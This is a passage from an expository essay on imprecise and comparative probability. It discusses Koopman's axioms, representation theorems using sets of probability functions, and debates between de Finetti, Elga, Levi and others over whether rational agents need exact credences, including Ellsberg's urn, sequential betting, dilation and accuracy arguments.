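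Suppes thought of an event's "true" probability as lying inside the interval. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Isaac Levi (1985) distinguishes an exact state of belief that we can measure only imprecisely from a state that is itself indeterminate, and argues that people often confuse the two. Suppes's intervals fit the first description, while Koopman's theory also allows for the second.

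### Sets of functions for incomplete orderings

Later theorems drop completeness and represent the ordering by a set of probability functions. The ordering contains exactly the comparisons on which all the functions agree. David Ríos Insua proved the basic theorem for finitely many possibilities in 1992. In *Subjective multi-prior probability* (2012), Alon and Lehrer proved a version that also covers infinitely many.

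Scott's condition is too weak for this purpose. Suppose there are four runners, w, x, y and z, and someone makes two judgements:

- "w or y" is at least as probable as "x or z".
- "w or z" is at least as probable as "x or y".

Every function p that respects both judgements makes w at least as probable as x, because adding the two inequalities and cancelling y and z, which each appear once on both sides, gives 2p(w) ≥ 2p(x). But the sum contains w and x twice, and Scott's condition only yields a conclusion about a pair that appears once. To apply it with the pair listed twice, we must already assume a comparison between w and x. A complete ordering supplies one, since if w were not at least as probable as x, then x would be more probable than w, which the condition rules out. Someone with an incomplete ordering may have no view about w and x, and then Scott's condition does not require any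 comparison between them.

The stronger condition, generalised cancellation, allows the last pair to appear any number of times. Ding and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Matthew Harrison-Trainor, Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard that some incomplete orderings satisfy Scott's condition but not the generalised one, so the stronger condition is necessary.

Koopman's axioms imply the stronger condition if the person has scales that they judge irrelevant to the propositions. For the four runners, one fair toss is enough. The first judgement applies if the coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. By composition and addition, the proposition that w wins, or y wins and the coin lands heads, or z wins and it lands tails, is at least as probable as the proposition that x wins, or z wins and the coin lands heads, or y wins and it lands tails. The parts that depend on y and z are equally probable,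 so they cancel, and w is at least as probable as x. Longer lists need more cases, but the argument is the same. For any finite stock of propositions, Ríos Insua's theorem then gives a set of probability functions that represents the person's unconditional comparisons.

They differ more in whether they need n-scales. In one of Alon and Lehrer's examples, the possibilities are the points of a line of length 1. For each region that covers half the line, one probability function halves the usual probability inside the region and raises it by half outside. The set representing the ordering contains all these functions and their averages. A region of length 0.5 then has a lower probability of 0.25 and an upper probability of 0.75. No two different regions are equally probable, so the ordering contains no n-scale. Koopman's method of measurement therefore couldn't begin without a coin from outside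 the example, but the set of functions still represents the ordering.

The drawback is that the set may not be unique. Alon and Lehrer choose the largest one, which in the finite case contains every function that almost agrees with the ordering. Klaus Nehring's 2009 theorem gives a unique closed and convex set, where convex means that the set includes all averages of its members. But the theorem assumes that every event can be split into two equally probable halves, which is very close to assuming Koopman's scales.

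A set of functions records which adviser gave which numbers, so it preserves the comparison between the copper rise and the copper rise-or-ticket that the intervals lost. Levi argues that sets also preserve distinctions that comparisons can't. Suppose one adviser gives rain and a strike each a probability of 0.2, another gives each 0.8, and both treat them as independent. Adding a third adviser, who averages the other two, changes no unconditional comparison, because an average can't reverse an inequality that both accept. But the third adviser gives rain a probability of 0.5 and rain with a strike 0.34, so a strike given rain has a probability of 0.68, against 0.5 for a strike alone. Under Koopman's relation, a strike given rain is therefore exactly as probable as a strike when there are two advisers, but not when there are three. The unconditional orderings in Ríos Insua's theorem omit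 this difference.

"More probable" also becomes ambiguous with a set of functions. It could mean that every function gives a strictly higher number, or that every function gives at least as high a number and some function gives a higher one. Koopman's definition corresponds to the second reading. If a lone adviser gives v a probability of 2/3 and w 1/3, v is more probable in both senses. If a second adviser gives each 1/2, v is more probable only in the second sense. The relation "at least as probable" between v and w is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether v is more probable in the first sense. Ding and colleagues therefore take both "at least as probable" and the first sense of "more probable" as basic, and prove a theorem for the two together.

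*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) gives a theorem for an incomplete relation that compares only single possibilities with sets of them, and examines when a single probability function can respect it. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) starts from comparisons between gambles. It recovers de Finetti's result that a coherent system can always be extended to give a further bounded gamble an exact price, and characterises the admissible prices. Someone who has no price for such a gamble can therefore adopt one without becoming incoherent, but this doesn't mean they already had that price.

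### Whether Koopman was a forerunner

Later writers describe Koopman's role differently. Suppes wrote that Koopman introduced lower and upper probabilities explicitly but used them only as a technical device for defining probabilities, as analysts use lower and upper measures. He credited the first conceptual discussions to Smith in 1961 and Good in 1962. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, writes that Koopman formalised Keynes's partial ordering and that Smith, Good, Levi and others later worked in the same direction. Levi lists Koopman with Smith and Good among writers who explored upper and lower probabilities or sets of functions. The historical appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has sections on Keynes, Good and Levi but none on Koopman.

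Koopman's 1940 papers support Suppes on one point. Koopman reserved numerical probability for appraisable pairs and did not say how someone whose interval runs from 0.354 to 0.617 should bet or act. Smith's betting rule gave the interval's two endpoints a use of their own.

But Suppes also named Koopman among authors whose theories "almost uniformly" tend to guarantee a unique probability distribution, and Koopman's does so only if the ordering leaves no gap between the two limits. If Koopman had wanted only to define exact probabilities, he could have assumed completeness and dropped the axioms of alternative presumption and subdivision, since they would then have been theorems. He kept them because he meant the theory to cover people who can't compare everything. Miranda's description is therefore more accurate about the ordering, while Suppes's is more accurate about the numbers.

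## Whether a rational agent needs exact probabilities

Koopman's axioms permit someone to leave two propositions uncompared. They do not prove that doing so is ever rational, and they contain no rule for choosing between options that depend on such propositions. A critic can therefore accept every axiom and still hold that a fully rational person would compare every pair of propositions.

### Intervals as incomplete knowledge

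De Finetti thought that an ideal agent would have an exact probability for everything. According to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011), he knew of Koopman's work and saw numerical lower and upper probabilities as a development of Keynes's ideas. In a 1931 essay, he granted that people's opinions are often vague, but replied that every quantity we measure has the same problem. Just as experimental scientists work with a fictitious world in which quantities have exact values, he replaced his own vague mood with the opinions of a fictitious agent who could grade every belief without hesitation.

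He also complained that imprecision spreads. Suppose the probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability of a cure given a visit is between 0.25 and 0.40. Then we can conclude only that the probability of both is between 0.20 and 0.38. That is inconvenient, but it gives us no reason to think that the person has exact opinions.

In 1962 de Finetti and Savage compared imprecise probabilities to the area of a partly measured triangle. If the longest side is 6 cm and the shortest is 5 cm, the area is between 12 and about 13.6 square centimetres. The triangle has a definite area, but we can't calculate it because we haven't measured the third side. De Finetti and Savage thought that an interval for a probability likewise reflects incomplete knowledge of a person's opinion, and that even the person who holds the opinion may know it incompletely.

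The analogy assumes there is an exact opinion to discover. Daniel Ellsberg published an example in 1961 that casts doubt on this. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had an exact probability for blue, their preference for red would put it below 1/3. Yellow would then be above 1/3 and "red or yellow" above 2/3, so they should prefer it to "blue or yellow", which has probability 2/3.

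The choices make sense if blue has an indeterminate probability, from 0 to 2/3, and people judge each bet by the lowest probability of winning it. That lowest probability is 1/3 for red but 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" but 1/3 for "red or yellow". The evidence about real people is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than usually thought. It also cites a rival explanation, that people suspect anyone offering a bet has an advantage over them.

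### Two hundred tickets

De Finetti and Savage were responding to a betting rule that Cedric Smith proposed in 1961. Under Smith's rule, someone bets on an event at any price below its lower probability and against it at any price above its upper probability. At prices in between, they may decline to bet. De Finetti's ideal agent has a single price for the event and accepts any bet at a better price.

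De Finetti and Savage tested Smith's rule with 200 tickets. A hundred pay €100 each if it rains, and their prices are €1, €2 and so on up to €100. The other hundred have the same prices but pay €100 each if it stays dry. An agent who gives rain a probability of exactly 0.63 buys every ticket that at least breaks even on average. They assumed that an agent with the interval 0.53 to 0.73 would apply the rule to each ticket separately.

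| | Exactly 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets on rain | 63 | 53 |
| Tickets on no rain | 37 | 27 |
| Total cost | €2,719 | €1,809 |
| Profit if it rains | €3,581 | €3,491 |
| Profit if it stays dry | €981 | €891 |

The agent with the interval ends up €90 worse off whatever the weather, because it skips ten tickets on rain, priced from €54 to €63, and ten on no rain, priced from €28 to €37. Together these tickets cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000, since ten of them must win.

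Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the mistake is judging each ticket separately. An agent with one exact probability can do this and still arrive at the best combination, but the method fails for an agent with a set of probability functions. A ticket on rain for €54 may be unattractive to someone who isn't sure that rain has a probability above 0.53, but together with a ticket on no rain for €37, it costs €91 and returns €100 whether or not it rains. An agent who compares whole combinations will not choose one that does worse than another in every case, and can buy exactly what the agent at 0.63 buys.

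The example depends on taking the midpoint of the interval. An agent who gave rain a probability of 0.60 would make a profit of €3,350 if it rained, less than the €3,491 from Smith's rule. An agent with no opinion about rain could still guarantee a profit of €2,450 by buying the 50 cheapest tickets of each kind.

### Elga's two bets

This reply assumes that the agent can see all the tickets at once and choose a combination. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers bets offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows in advance that both bets will be offered, cares only about money, and will not change their mind about rain between the two offers.

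Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both seems irrational. An agent with an exact probability for rain will never refuse both, because Bet A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and Bet B is favourable if it is above 0.4. But suppose the agent's probability for rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Refusing Bet A is better at values above 0.6, and refusing Bet B is better at values below 0.4. If rationality permits any choice that is best at some value in the range, the agent may refuse both.

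Elga argues that no other rule works. An agent could bet as if rain had the midpoint probability of 0.45, but would then have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. It is hard to see how evidence too thin to justify an exact probability could justify an exact price. Another proposed rule narrows the interval to 0.6 to 0.8 once the agent refuses Bet A, so that the agent will accept Bet B. But refusing a bet, like putting on a raincoat, is not evidence of rain and should not make the agent more confident of it.

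The remaining proposals require the agent's choices to fit together, either because the agent should stick to a plan or because a sequence of choices can be irrational even when each choice is rational. Elga objects that once an agent has refused Bet A, Bet B has the same consequences as it would if nobody had offered Bet A. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

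Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, and Elga admits to having no further argument against this. Other defenders of imprecise credences looked for a rule that avoids it. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value, often called maximin. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through what happens when an agent who follows this rule thinks ahead:

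- After accepting Bet A, the agent can accept Bet B and be sure of $5, or refuse it and face a minimum expected value of −$5. The agent will accept.
- After refusing Bet A, the agent can accept Bet B, with a minimum expected value of −$7.50, or refuse it and have $0. The agent will refuse.

Accepting Bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts both bets. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves more generally that maximin agents never refuse both bets if they are certain that they will remain rational, keep the same opinions and remember what they chose. Even under these assumptions, Levi's more permissive rule can allow an agent to refuse both.

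In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that maximin escapes the argument, but pointed out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own bets. Someone who might pay 45 cents for a $1 ticket on rain might just as easily refuse on a whim, and so can't count on accepting Bet B later.

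Mahtani's objection is strong against maximin as an account of ordinary people, but weaker against maximin as an ideal, since an ideal agent could follow the rule reliably. But the ideal agent's prices would be exact. If its probability interval for rain were 0.1 to 0.8, it would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and up to 20 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Part of Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule therefore applies to maximin too.

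Anyone who wants to act on incomplete comparisons therefore needs to add a rule to Koopman's axioms, and the available rules have costs.

### Thin evidence

The main argument against requiring exact probabilities is that the evidence often doesn't support them. Elga, who defends the requirement, gives an example that illustrates this argument. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? A more powerful mind with the same evidence seems no better placed to answer 0.54 rather than 0.18.

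Konek gives two versions of the argument. The first is that incomplete and unspecific evidence warrants correspondingly incomplete comparisons. The second starts from the principle that people should hold the least informative opinions consistent with their evidence. Adding a comparison always makes a set of opinions more informative, so people should not add one that their evidence doesn't require. Konek quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who says that adopting an exact credence often amounts to pretending to have "lots and lots of information that you simply don't have".

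Defenders of exact credences can reply that a single probability function also reflects how much evidence someone has, because it determines how far each probability would move in response to new evidence. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally probable. For each coin, the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 11/12 for the other.

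This is a good reply to the charge that exact numbers hide ignorance. It is less effective against Konek, because the function still ranks heads on the unfamiliar coin above 499 tickets in a thousand and below 501, and the question was whether the evidence supports that ranking. It also relies on treating every bias as equally probable. Chandler shows why this is a problem. Suppose a car travels 120 km at a steady speed between 60 and 120 km/h, so that the journey takes between one and two hours. If equal ranges of speed are equally probable, the probability of a speed below 80 km/h is 1/3. But a speed below 80 km/h means a journey of more than an hour and a half, which has probability 1/2 if equal ranges of time are equally probable. No single function can make equal ranges equally probable for both speed and time.

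A set of probability functions can reflect thin evidence if it includes enough of them. But a set that contains every function supports hardly any comparisons, and evidence does little to narrow it, because some of its members assign almost all their probability to one speed and others to another. The argument from thin evidence therefore supports having some gaps but doesn't determine how large they should be.

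It also doesn't follow that a person must avoid an exact number just because the evidence doesn't single one out. Elga requires each rational person to have exact credences but allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones. The dispute is over whether a person may, or must, adopt one of several permissible numbers when the evidence doesn't favour it over the others. Joyce thinks adopting one goes beyond the evidence, while Elga thinks a person who doesn't adopt one will have no satisfactory way to make decisions.

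### Comparisons that lead to sure losses

In *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, Icard (2016) evaluates comparisons directly, without first turning them into numbers. As Ding and colleagues explain it, his result assumes a link between judgement and choice. Someone who judges rain more probable than snow prefers a prize if it rains to the same prize if it snows, and will give up something to get the first. Someone who judges them equally probable has no such preference. Given this link, an agent's comparisons force them into dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative however things turn out, exactly when the comparisons fit no set of probability functions.

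The faulty ordering of the five runners illustrates one direction. Someone with that ordering would take the four tickets they consider worse in Snow's example and pay a cent each to exchange them for the four they consider better. The two sets of tickets pay the same whoever wins, so the person spends four cents and gains nothing.

A person who can't compare rain with copper has no preference of this kind between them, and so doesn't pay to exchange one for the other. Icard's result doesn't support completeness, because an agent whose comparisons fit many probability functions is as safe as one whose comparisons fit only one. An agent who obeys Koopman's axioms and has scales unrelated to the propositions passes the test for any finite number of unconditional comparisons, because some set of probability functions always fits them.

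The result doesn't show that incompleteness is rational either, because agents with exact probabilities also avoid the dominated actions. The link covers only choices on which the agent has made a comparison, whereas Elga's bets cause a problem because the agent has no settled view of which option is better. De Finetti could also accept the theorem and treat the set of functions as a list of candidates for one exact opinion.

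### The prisoner and the jailer

A theory of rational belief also has to explain how people learn, and sets of probability functions do this well in an example from Ding and colleagues. A patient has just heard of a gland and a disease, and has no opinion about either. Her doctor tells her that if the gland is swollen, she is more likely than not to have the disease. She discards every probability function inconsistent with this. When an examination shows that the gland is swollen, all the remaining functions give the disease a probability above one half. With a single function, she would have needed an exact probability for a disease she had just heard of, and a way to revise it when the doctor gave her only a comparison.

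The three prisoners puzzle is much less comfortable for the imprecise view. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If c is the one spared, the jailer has to name b. If a is spared, the jailer can name either b or c. Let q be the probability of naming b in that case. The probability that a will be spared, given the jailer's answer, is then

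$$\frac{q/3}{q/3+1/3}=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If q is 1/2, a's probability of being spared stays at 1/3. But if a has no idea how the jailer chooses, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability widens from exactly 1/3 to the whole interval from 0 to 1/2. This widening is called dilation.

If the jailer had named c, the effect would have been the same. So a knows beforehand that either answer will replace 1/3 with the interval from 0 to 1/2. Critics find it strange that learning something should make an opinion less definite no matter what is learned. Chandler cites the philosopher Roger White as finding dilation counterintuitive and Joyce as defending it. With an exact q this can't happen, because 1/3 is the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is.

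The best defence is that the two answers lead to the same interval but different opinions. If the jailer always names b when possible, hearing "b" raises a's chance to 1/2 and hearing "c" reduces it to 0. If the jailer always names c when possible, the effects are reversed. Each function in the set still averages to 1/3 over the two answers. How the answer affects a's chance depends on the jailer's unknown habit, but the original 1/3 did not. The interval omits which function gives which value, as in the comparison of metal prices.

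Koopman's axioms allow dilation but limit it. By the axiom of alternative presumption, if a's survival is no more probable, given either answer, than winning a lottery with half the tickets, then it is no more probable than that before the answer. The original 1/3 must therefore lie within the range that the two later intervals span, as it does here.

Dilation becomes more troubling when people act on it. Suppose an onlooker who follows maximin can buy a $1 ticket on a's survival for 30 cents. Before the jailer speaks, the ticket has an expected profit of about 3.3 cents. Afterwards, its minimum expected value is a loss of 30 cents, so the onlooker would refuse it. Knowing this in advance, the onlooker would pay up to 3.3 cents not to hear the jailer before buying. Elga pointed out this problem with maximin. The defence of dilation explains why the onlooker's range of probabilities widens,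 but it doesn't make paying to avoid information seem sensible.

### Accuracy

A separate debate, which doesn't concern betting, is about whether imprecise credences can be accurate. An exact credence in rain is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if it rains, and the closer it is to 0 if it doesn't. Suppose we can also give an interval one accuracy score for rain and one for no rain, on the same scale. As an exact credence rises from 0 to 1, its score for rain rises steadily from the worst to the best, so some exact credence x has the same score for rain as the interval. If the interval had a better score than x for no rain, nobody who cared about accuracy should ever adopt x. But x might be exactly right for a lottery with known chances, so x must score at least as well as the interval in both cases.

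On similar grounds, Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that a concern for accuracy can't require anyone to have imprecise credences. A defender of imprecise credences can deny that an interval has a single accuracy score. If it rains, some values between 0.1 and 0.9 are closer to the truth than 0.5 and others are further away, so the interval's accuracy may also be a range. The argument then no longer works, but the defender has to explain when one range of scores is better than another.

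Scoring comparisons directly would avoid having to score intervals, but might not support the same axioms. Ding and colleagues, citing 2014 work by Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy, suggest that someone concerned only with accuracy might want to drop some of the principles that every set of probability functions imposes.
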